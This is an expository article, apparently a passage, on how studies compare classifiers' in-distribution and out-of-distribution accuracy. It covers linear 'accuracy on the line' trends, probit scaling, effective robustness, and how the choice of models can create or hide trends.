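# Sampling design and spurious trends in out-of-distribution robustness studies

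## How accuracy on familiar and shifted data is compared

Out-of-distribution robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data. For example, a classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes, may learn from pictures taken in one country and then have to work on pictures from another, where its accuracy usually falls. To study this drop, researchers usually test dozens or thousands of models on both familiar and shifted data, plot each model's two accuracies as a point, and draw conclusions from the pattern of the points. The points often lie close to a straight line.

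In this field, a distribution means the source of the examples together with its regularities, such as which objects appear, how often, and against what backgrounds. A model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is its share of correct answers on held-out data from the same distribution as the task's training data, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its share on test data from a different distribution. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss, a measure of error, on the training examples. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that ERM can do well when training and test data share a distribution and may fail severely when they do not.

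One cause of such failures is a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training distribution but misleads in another. In a clinical example from *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a model that reads notes from several hospitals may link an acronym used at only one site with an outcome that is common there. The model then makes errors when the outcome's prevalence at each site no longer matches the training data.

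### ImageNet and its second test set

The standard example of an ID/OOD pair comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its usual test set holds 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate images from the photo site Flickr, limited to uploads from about the same period as the original. At least ten paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each grid of 48 candidates and picked out the images that belonged to a given class. The team then sampled ten images per class, 10,000 in total, that workers had selected about as often as the original test images, and removed wrong labels by hand.

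Every model was less accurate on the new test set than on the old one. ResNet-152, a widely used network, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way. The ranking of the models hardly changed, though, and a model's accuracy on the old test set predicted its accuracy on the new one very well.

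### From trained models to a cloud of points

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, set out the method in three steps:

1. Train many models on data from one distribution, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the optimisation algorithm, the random seed and so on.
2. Test every model on two test sets, one from the training distribution and one from another.
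3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical.

A study's testbed is the set of models it evaluates and plots. The first step requires some care in defining what counts as "a model."

A training run is one complete training of one model. A neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, typically start at random values. Training adjusts them after each batch of examples, usually over many passes through the data, called epochs. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment and normally changes during the run. The training schedule consists of the planned length of the run and how the learning rate changes over it. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce different models. Researchers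 can save the weights at any point in a run. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model with its own ID and OOD accuracy.

Studies differ in what each plotted point represents. In most of the plots by Miller and colleagues, a point is a single model, with no averaging over seeds, but they also test networks after every epoch. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) do the same in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, so each run traces a path across the plot. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) apply the method to language models, using losses instead of accuracies, and collect 200 to 800 checkpoints for each model configuration, across training, model sizes and seeds. A run can therefore appear as one point or many. Successive checkpoints from a run are closely related because each is an altered copy of the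 one before, so a hundred of them provide much less independent evidence than a hundred separate runs.

### Probit and logit axes

Before fitting a line, most studies stretch both axes. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, and a quantity with such limits can follow a straight line only over part of its range. The first ImageNetV2 fit shows the difficulty. On the raw scale Recht and colleagues found

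new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points,

which describes most of their models well but gives a negative accuracy to any model that scores below about 18% on the original test.

The logit and probit transforms remove accuracy's limits at 0% and 100%. The logit of an accuracy *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The probit of *a* is Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve; it is the point with a share *a* of the area under the curve to its left. Both transforms turn 50% into 0, extend to infinity in either direction, and give more room to differences near the ends. On the logit scale, the step from 98% to 99% is more than seventeen times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. This is fitting because the first step halves the error rate, while the second lowers it only from 50% to 49%.

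A small model by Recht and colleagues shows why a straight line might appear on such a scale at all. Suppose that each image has a difficulty, that difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that a classifier with skill *s* gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

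The probit transform removes the outer Φ and leaves a linear function of skill, *s*. Two test sets with different μ and σ give two such functions, and eliminating *s* gives a straight line between the two transformed accuracies. Its slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and its intercept is (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1), where 1 marks the original test set and 2 the new one. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this for the true explanation, but it makes the central assumption easy to see, which is that classifiers differ only in *s* and the same images are hard for all of them. There is no reason to expect a classifier with a different order of difficulty to fall on the line.

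The probit and logit transforms improve a fit that is already good. Andreassen and colleagues compared the scales by R², the share of the variation in the points that a line accounts for. For ImageNet, R² was 0.984 on the raw scale, 0.995 with probit and 0.996 with logit. The choice of scale matters much more near 0% or 100% accuracy than in the middle of the range.

### Effective robustness

The line relating in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy lets researchers separate robustness from general competence. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) starts with two hypothetical models. One has 80% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy, and the other has 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses only 5. The second model's one-point OOD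 lead could come entirely from its higher ID accuracy, which confounds the comparison.

Comparing the drops in accuracy does not solve the problem either, because the drop varies with ID accuracy. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet loses 12.5 points and PNASNet-large, the most accurate model on the original test, loses 10.7, although both lie close to the common line.

The remedy of Taori and colleagues is to ask how far a model exceeds the OOD accuracy that one would expect from its ID accuracy. They fit a line to a chosen set of ordinary models, those without any special measure for robustness. This is the baseline fit, written β. The effective robustness ρ of a model *f* is then

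ρ(*f*) = OOD accuracy of *f* − β(ID accuracy of *f*).

On the plot, ρ is the vertical distance from a model's point to the line after the line is converted back to percentages. An ordinary model should have a ρ near zero.

For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues publish the fit

logit(new accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(original accuracy) − 0.4896.

A model with 76% ID accuracy has odds of a correct answer of 0.76 / 0.24 ≈ 3.17, and the logarithm of those odds is 1.153. Multiplying this by 0.9225 and subtracting 0.4896 gives 0.574, which converts back to a predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^−0.574), or about 64.0%. If the model actually reaches 67% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is about 3 points, whereas an actual accuracy of 64% would mean it has none.

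The same calculation works for real models. The table applies the fit to accuracies that Recht and colleagues report.

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy predicted by the fit (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (pre-neural method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 25.8 | −1.7 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 43.8 | +0.2 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 0.0 |
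| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | +0.3 |
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 72.4 | −0.2 |

The four neural networks sit within a third of a point of the line, well inside the sampling error of a 10,000-image test. They are this close partly because Andreassen and colleagues fitted the line to the public results of the same ImageNetV2 study. The Fisher-vector model looks fragile or robust depending on how the analyst scales the axes, even though its test scores are the same. It falls 1.7 points short of the logit-scale line's prediction but beats the raw-scale line's prediction of 18.8% by more than 5 points.

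A model with high effective robustness (ρ) can still have low OOD accuracy. The fit predicts 38% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy. A model that reached 45% instead would have 7 points of effective robustness but would still do far worse on the new images than an off-the-shelf ResNet-152. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of a model with some robustness technique minus that of the same model without it. The two measures can have opposite signs. On a test based on the worst frame in short video clips, models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. The training had lowered ID accuracy so much that the models exceeded the fit's much lower prediction of their OOD accuracy.

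### The points as a sample

Researchers use these plots to judge more than the robustness of single models. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) sort the possible clouds of points into five shapes and give the usual interpretation of each.

- A rising line indicates a mild shift, under which gains in ID accuracy come with gains in OOD accuracy.
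- A vertical strip indicates underspecification: many models reach the same ID accuracy but differ in OOD accuracy, because the training data do not settle which features a model should use.
- A flat line at low OOD accuracy indicates a shift so severe that nothing useful carries over.
- A shapeless cloud also indicates underspecification, on a task hard enough to leave the models at varied ID accuracies.
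- A falling line is an inverse correlation: models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, as happens when they gain the former by relying on spurious features.

The shape of the plot depends partly on which models were chosen for the sample, though all five interpretations treat it as a fact about the task and its data. If a researcher keeps only ImageNet models with ID accuracies between 75% and 77%, the published fit rises only from 62.8% to 65.1% over that range, while each plotted OOD accuracy has a sampling error of up to one point either way. With ordinary scatter between models added, the points could easily look like a short vertical cluster, and the near-perfect line through the full testbed would be hard to see, even though the images were the same.

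A spurious trend is a pattern, or the absence of one, that results from how researchers selected models or test items. (A spurious feature, by contrast, is a feature of the data that misleads a model.) Researchers hold three views on which aspects of an ID/OOD plot come from the data and which from the selection. Miller and colleagues find the same line across so many kinds of model that it looks like a property of the shift itself. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because their selection of models was biased. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, attribute the rising line to the test data, because pooling dissimilar examples can hide groups in which the relation reverses.

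Whether ID accuracy can stand in for robustness depends on whether its linear relation to OOD accuracy is real and general. Developers commonly choose among candidate models, settings and checkpoints by their accuracy on held-out data, and labelled data from the place of deployment may not exist. If the relation is real and general, this practice is sound. Miller and colleagues conclude that better ID performance reliably brings better OOD performance, though they leave open whether improving ID performance is the best way to improve OOD performance. If the relation can vanish or reverse, the practice may discard the most robust models without anyone noticing. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites the mix of positive, absent and negative correlations as sufficient reason not to rely on validation data from another distribution.

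Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark suited to exposing reliance on spurious features should not produce a strong rising line, so a benchmark that does is the wrong place to look for the benefit of removing such features. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude from their plots for language models that the pretraining data largely determine the curve, and that developers can therefore choose an architecture for training efficiency with little worry about how the model will do on other tasks.

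## The view that the trend is a property of the data shift

Miller and colleagues raise the possibility that, for certain shifts and kinds of model, OOD accuracy depends only on ID accuracy. The linear trend would then be a property of the pair of datasets, and any sensible testbed would reveal it.

Classical theory gave little reason to expect this. Its guarantees limit the difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy to some distance between the two distributions. On the plot, this allows models to lie anywhere in a band around the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found that models lay close to a line, often well below the diagonal.

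### Thousands of models on one line

They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations of these models and their checkpoints. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and logistic regression to the large neural networks of the time.

The shifts also had very different origins. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are later reproductions of its test set, and CINIC-10 and STL-10 contain ImageNet images of similar classes. CIFAR-10-C is the original test set with fog, blur, noise and other corruptions added. In FMoW-WILDS, models classify land use in satellite images. The ID images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The OOD score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions. In iWildCam-WILDS, models identify animals photographed by automatic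 cameras, and the OOD images come from cameras absent from the training data. In YCB-Objects, models estimate an object's position and orientation in computer-generated scenes.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² on probit axes | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
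| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | new background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The iWildCam fits are the loosest, partly because many species have ten or fewer test images, which makes the scores noisy. The other R² values are very high, though a wide range of accuracies in a testbed inflates R², because departures of a point or two from the fit are then small compared with the total variation.

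In the experiments most important to the question of sampling, Miller and colleagues changed how they trained the models. On CIFAR-10 they did this with three model families, of low, medium and high accuracy: ridge regression on raw pixels, a random-features model (a linear classifier on randomly chosen image features), and ResNets. They compared each new model with the line they had already found for the main testbed.

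- They varied the hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training. For ResNets these included depths from 18 to 101 layers and learning rates from 0.00001 to 10.
- They scored each ResNet after every one of its 350 epochs.
- They trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

In all three experiments R² was 0.99, and the changes moved models along the line but not off it. The same tests on CINIC-10, the fog corruption and FMoW-WILDS gave the same result, with R² above 0.99 for average accuracy on FMoW and above 0.91 for worst-region accuracy. If this held everywhere, the choice of checkpoint or training schedule would determine where on the line a study's points fall, but could never create or hide the line.

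The every-epoch test is weaker evidence than its R² suggests. Most of the variation within a run comes from the early epochs, when both accuracies rise quickly. A small reversal late in training, when ID accuracy has almost stopped changing, would barely lower the R² for the whole run.

The clearest departures from the line came from models trained on other data. Pretrained networks first learn from a large general dataset and are then often fine-tuned, meaning that training continues on the task's own data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on the line of models trained from scratch. On iWildCam they followed a different line, which also moved with the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 formed another line on CIFAR-10.2, closer to the diagonal but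 still below it. Miller and colleagues infer that the usual drop in accuracy comes partly from a bias towards the data a model trained on and partly from the new test images being harder.

They therefore restrict their formal conjecture to ERM models trained only on the ID distribution. For shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet to ImageNetV2 and FMoW, every such model should have an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of

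Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset).

This claim is much stricter than a high R², since one ordinary training run that misses the trend by several points would refute it. Miller and colleagues regard their experiments as evidence for the conjecture, not proof. In 2025, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found comparable curves for language models.

### The same line from a single training run

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated the line without labels for the shifted data. They measured agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction, and plotted each pair of models by its ID and OOD agreement. Wherever accuracies lay close to a line, agreements between neural networks did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. For FMoW, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Where the trend in accuracy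 was weak, the trend in agreement was also weak. On Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of tissue images, R² was 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement.

They then replaced the collection of separate models with checkpoints from a single training run. They saved the predictions of a ResNet-18 every five epochs as it trained on CIFAR-10, and those of a ResNet-50 after every epoch on ImageNet. The line for agreement between pairs of checkpoints matched the accuracy line in slope and intercept. They used it to predict the OOD accuracy of each checkpoint, with an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. The corresponding errors for separately trained models were 1.11 and 2.06 points.

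A single architecture traces the same line within a single run, which supports the idea that the line does not come from mixing many architectures in one plot. However, Baek and colleagues reused Miller and colleagues' testbed for seven of the eight main shifts, so those fits do not independently replicate the trend. Both single-run tests also used shifts where the trend was already known to be almost perfectly linear.

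### Different shapes for different tasks

Results were more mixed across a broader set of shifts. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, starting from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They grouped 36 datasets into ten tasks. The datasets within a task share their classes but differ in, for example, drawing style or camera location, so a network fine-tuned on one can be tested OOD on another. This produced 172 ID/OOD pairs.

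For each architecture and dataset, they combined two learning rates, two training lengths (10 or 100 epochs) and three ways of altering the training images. They trained either the whole network or only its last layer, on all the data or on at most 100 or 10 images per class. They chose the learning rates and training lengths after a wider search on three datasets, keeping values that included the best-performing setting for every architecture. To save computation, they did not repeat configurations with different random seeds. Their scatter plots include only the runs that trained the whole network on all the data, so each plot shows at most 108 networks.

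The pattern of points depended largely on the task. Nearly all pairs from OfficeHome and DomainNet, which mix photographs with drawings and clip art, showed a clear rising relation, as did FMoW and iWildCam. SVIRO, a set of simulated car interiors, almost always showed a vertical strip, as did Camelyon17. PACS and VLCS, which each combine images from several sources, showed either a rising relation or a vertical strip. Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, showed either a flat line near zero OOD accuracy or a shapeless cloud.

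Wenzel and colleagues concluded that the straight-line trend is not a general rule. Yet if the data determine the trend's shape, one would expect that shape to change with the task and persist across architectures.

None of their plots showed a falling line. They reported no trade-off in which more accurate models overfit to spurious features, and suggested that such trade-offs may be uncommon in test sets not built to be adversarial. They advised practitioners who want better OOD accuracy to concentrate on ID accuracy. The averages for the nine architectures fit this advice. DeiT, a vision transformer, had the lowest error on both ID data (10.1%) and OOD data (36.4%), and DenseNet had the highest on both (14.5% and 44.3%).

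The relation within individual pairs was weaker. Wenzel and colleagues computed a rank correlation for each pair and then averaged them, because pooling easy and hard pairs can produce an upward trend that no single pair shows. The average correlation between ID and OOD error was 0.49, higher than for any other measure taken on ID data, but accuracy on another, held-out OOD dataset was a better predictor.

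The absence of a falling line is also weak evidence against an inverse trend, because the study used only two training lengths and no repeated seeds. It could easily have missed a reversal between neighbouring epochs or between seeds. Teney and colleagues later reproduced its vertical strip for Camelyon17 by plotting only models trained for one fixed number of epochs.

### A Gaussian model of the shift

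Miller and colleagues offer a deliberately simple theory of how a shift could produce a line. There are two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers from a normal distribution with mean *y*μ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·*x*. It is right when *y*(θ·*x*) is positive, and this quantity is normal with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Hence

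Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ. Here α rescales the difference between the classes, γ rescales the noise, and Δ is a random direction of length 1 along which the class means move by an amount β. The same calculation for the shifted data gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first part is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. Only the last term can push a classifier off the line, and its size depends on how far θ points along Δ. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed without knowledge of it, and θ·Δ / ‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√*d*. Theorem 1 makes this precise: with probability at least 1 − δ, the departure from the line on the probit scale is at most

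(β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / *d*).

If α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have about 81.5% OOD accuracy. The bound at 95% probability allows a departure from this value of about 0.1 percentage points with 100,000 dimensions and nearly 4 percentage points with 100.

The theorem assumes that the classifier θ is independent of the shift direction Δ. Miller and colleagues name two ways this assumption can fail. An adversary may choose Δ after seeing the models, or pretraining data may contain information about Δ. The assumption also fails when a researcher picks checkpoints by their OOD accuracy, because θ then depends on Δ.

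Spurious features are the most serious case. If a tissue classifier relies partly on the colour of a hospital's stain, and the shift changes that colour, then Δ points along a feature the classifier has learned. Classifiers that rely on the colour to different degrees will deviate from the line by different amounts. The theorem therefore explains why a line appears when the shift is unrelated to what the models learned, but it cannot show that real shifts are of this kind.

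Miller and colleagues could test one prediction of the model. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so let the ID data have a general covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread in every direction. Adding equal noise in all directions increases the variance proportionally less in directions where the images already vary a lot. How much accuracy a classifier loses then depends on which directions it uses, so classifiers no longer fall on a common line. If the shift instead multiplies Σ by a constant, every classifier's probit accuracy shrinks by the same factor and the classifiers stay on a common line.

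R² was only 0.44 on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise that was equal in all directions. R² rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. This is some of the best evidence for the view that the trend is a property of the shift, because both plots contain the same models and only the noise differs.

### Models that fail on the same images

Other explanations start from the difficulty of the test images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) illustrates this with a test set made of easy and hard images. If classifiers' accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of their accuracy on the easy ones, and a new test set has a different mix of the two, then their accuracies on the new and original test sets fall on a straight line when plotted against each other.

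Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, base a more general argument on the similarity of models. If two classifiers with accuracies μ₁ and μ₂ made mistakes independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) of the images. For two models with 75% accuracy, this share is 62.5%. On ImageNet, the observed shares are about 25 percentage points higher than they would be under independence.

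The dominance probability of two models is the probability that the less accurate one classifies an image correctly while the more accurate one gets it wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs. If it were zero for every pair, each model would correctly classify every image that the less accurate models do, and more.

If three ordered models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle model correctly classifies a band of images, 10% of the ID test set, that the weakest gets wrong. The best model also correctly classifies a second band of 10% that the other two get wrong. If both bands grow or shrink by about the same factor in the shifted data, the two steps in OOD accuracy are about equal and the three points lie close to a line. If the lower band grows to 40% of the images and the upper one disappears, the OOD accuracies can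 be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two.

The argument therefore also requires the two distributions to be close. Mania and Sra consider every set of three models and every pattern of successes and failures in which at least one model succeeds and at least one fails. If a pattern has probability *p* on the ID data, its probability on the OOD data must lie between (1 − δ₁)*p* − ν₁ and (1 + δ₂)*p* + ν₂. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 meet this condition for all 274,560 patterns with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008.

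For ordered models with ID accuracies μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ μ₃, they prove that the middle model's distance from the line through the other two is at most

(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 × 2(μ₃ − μ₂)(μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁),

plus a small amount that depends on ν₁ and ν₂. In the example with 60%, 70% and 80%, the total is 5.5 points. When dominance probabilities may be as high as 0.05, the limit rises to 8.4 points. If the models made independent mistakes instead, a shift within the same limits could give OOD accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, with the middle model more than 16 points off the line.

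These limits are much looser than the actual trend. All 66 models fall within about one point of the probit line, so the theory explains why there should be a rough line but not why the fit is so close. Mania and Sra also found that two line segments on the raw scale fit almost as well as one probit line, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998. A good probit fit is therefore weak evidence that the data resemble the Gaussian model.

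Both of their conditions refer to a particular set of models. Adding a model to the testbed adds patterns to check, and the two distributions may no longer count as close. The new model may also make different mistakes from the others. Mania and Sra guess that this is true of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images that lies above the ImageNetV2 line. They leave open whether models resemble each other because of their training data, their design or something else. On this theory the line is a property of the shift and the testbed together, which is a weaker claim than the conjecture of Miller and colleagues.

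### Exceptions that Miller and colleagues reported

Miller and colleagues also describe models that must leave a probit line. Each starts as a model on the line, with its answers replaced by random guesses on some share of the inputs. As that share grows, both accuracies fall in proportion towards chance, tracing a straight path on the raw scale. This path is curved on the probit scale, so it cannot follow the line.

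The fit that Baek and colleagues give for CIFAR-10.1 has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, and it predicts 87.9% OOD accuracy for a model with 95% ID accuracy. If this model guesses at random among the ten classes half the time, its ID accuracy falls to 52.5% and its OOD accuracy to 48.9%. The line predicts only 43.5% OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy, so random guessing raises the model's effective robustness by more than 5 points while making it much worse on both test sets. Miller and colleagues consider the intervention peculiar for this reason. They think a version of their conjecture covering all "useful" models trained on ID data is plausible, but they have no precise way to state it.

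Camelyon17 is a more troubling exception because the models tested on it are ordinary. The task is to tell whether a small image of lymph-node tissue contains tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The R² was 0.40, and it was still 0.39 when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten seeds. Strongly altering the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

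One possible cause is that the 85,054 OOD images come from only ten tissue slides, so many of them are very similar and the test set is effectively much smaller than its image count. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the data with near-copies. The spread in OOD accuracy increased far more when the near-copies were in the test set than when they were in the training set.

The choice of checkpoint also affected R² on Camelyon17. The R² of 0.39 is for models trained to convergence. When Miller and colleagues instead took the checkpoint with the best accuracy on ID validation data from each run, and again averaged over seeds, R² rose to 0.77. Selecting checkpoints on separate OOD validation data gave only 0.46. All three plots used the same tissue images and hospitals. They left explaining the difference to future work.

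## The view that the choice of models can create or hide a trend

Teney and colleagues, who also experimented on Camelyon17, argue that a study's choice of models can hide an inverse correlation. Wenzel and colleagues' plots showed no inverse correlations. This did not match Teney and colleagues' past experience, so they looked for them in datasets that OOD researchers commonly use.

They attribute a falling line to misspecification, their term for a conflict between the training objective and OOD accuracy. In such cases, a model can reach the lowest ID loss only by using features that are misleading on the shifted data, so better optimisation makes it less robust.

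### A thousand classifiers on ten networks

The Camelyon17 experiment started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the benchmark's creators had trained with different random seeds. Teney and colleagues froze every layer except the last. A frozen network *f* turns an image *x* into features *h* = *f*(*x*), and the last layer, a linear classifier, uses those features to compute a score for each class. For each network, the team retrained the last layer from random initial weights with ten seeds and for 1 to 10 epochs, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ERM classifiers.

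They also wanted models with a wider range of accuracies, without having to pick architectures by hand. For this second set they trained 24 linear classifiers *g*₁ to *g*₂₄ in parallel on the same features, with the loss

classification loss + λ × diversity loss, where λ = 10.

The diversity loss compares the classifiers in pairs:

diversity loss = Σ over training images Σ over pairs *i* < *j* of ∇*g*ᵢ(*h*) · ∇*g*ⱼ(*h*).

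The gradient ∇*g*ᵢ(*h*) measures how much a small change in each feature would change classifier *i*'s highest class score. The dot product of two gradients is large when both classifiers depend on the same features in the same way, so a low diversity loss requires the 24 classifiers to depend on different features. Each image contributes 276 pairs of gradients. Repeating the procedure for every network, seed and training length gave 24,000 "diverse" classifiers.

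Teney and colleagues plotted each of the ten networks separately. The retraining seed made little difference, but as the number of epochs varied, classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy in nearly every plot. The diverse classifiers extended this pattern to lower ID accuracies and made it much easier to see. In some plots, they also showed OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy to a peak before falling. Other plots were less clear because even the diverse classifiers left large areas empty.

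To show how earlier studies could have missed the pattern, Teney and colleagues then discarded most of their data and plotted only the ERM classifiers trained for 10 epochs, with all ten networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical strip like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found. Fixing the number of epochs removed the variation that had produced the falling pattern. Combining the networks added vertical spread, because networks with similar ID accuracy differ greatly in OOD accuracy. In the separate plots, the vertical axis runs from 65% to 90% for one network and from 45% to 70% for two others.

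The strip correctly shows that the ten networks differ in OOD accuracy for reasons unrelated to their ID accuracy. It becomes a spurious trend when a researcher concludes from it that ID and OOD accuracy are also unrelated within each network.

Earlier studies mostly used a variety of architectures to spread models across the plot. Teney and colleagues doubt that this works, because different architectures can share biases, such as a preference for simple features, and even convolutional networks and vision transformers fail in similar ways. If they are right, dozens of architectures may cover less of the plot than one architecture sampled at many stages of training.

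### Five more datasets

Reviewers of an earlier version asked why the paper concentrated on Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues added five datasets from the OOD literature, which they say they chose without knowing what patterns to expect. They trained standard models with ordinary methods, without the diversity loss, using ten seeds per experiment, and plotted every epoch. They report inverse patterns, "to different extent", on four of the five datasets.

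| Dataset | Task | OOD score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | assign paper abstracts to 172 subject categories | accuracy in another time period | clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | sort bird pictures into two classes | worst-group accuracy | clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | detect toxic internet comments | worst-group accuracy | visible trade-off after fine-tuning the whole network, minimal with a linear classifier on frozen features |
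| WildTime-Yearbook | classify yearbook portraits as male or female | average and worst-period accuracy in another time period | mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | predict whether a hospital patient will soon return | ranking quality (AUROC) in another time period | mostly rising |

On WildTime-arXiv, they fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a small language model, with five methods: ERM; resampling, which makes all categories equally frequent in training; mixup, which trains on blends of two examples; a selective form of mixup; and a correction for changed category frequencies. For each run, they marked the epochs with the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy. The two sets of epochs lie in different parts of the plot, so a developer who stopped each run at its best ID accuracy would miss its best OOD accuracy. There is also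 a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy across the methods.

Part of this trade-off may come from category frequencies rather than misleading cues in the abstracts. A model that favours the most common categories in the ID period gains ID accuracy but loses OOD accuracy if those categories later become rarer. Resampling and the frequency correction act directly on this preference. The trade-off across methods is therefore weaker evidence against Miller and colleagues' conjecture, which concerns only ERM, than the trade-off across the epochs of ordinary runs.

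Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset that pairs two classes of bird with two types of background. Most birds of a class share a background in the training data, and the test data reverse the association. The OOD score is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Teney and colleagues tested linear classifiers on features from a frozen ResNet-50 and fully fine-tuned ResNet-50s, and found inverse patterns in both. The variation is large, with the ID axis in one of the two plots running from 87% to 97% and the worst-group axis from 52% to 88%.

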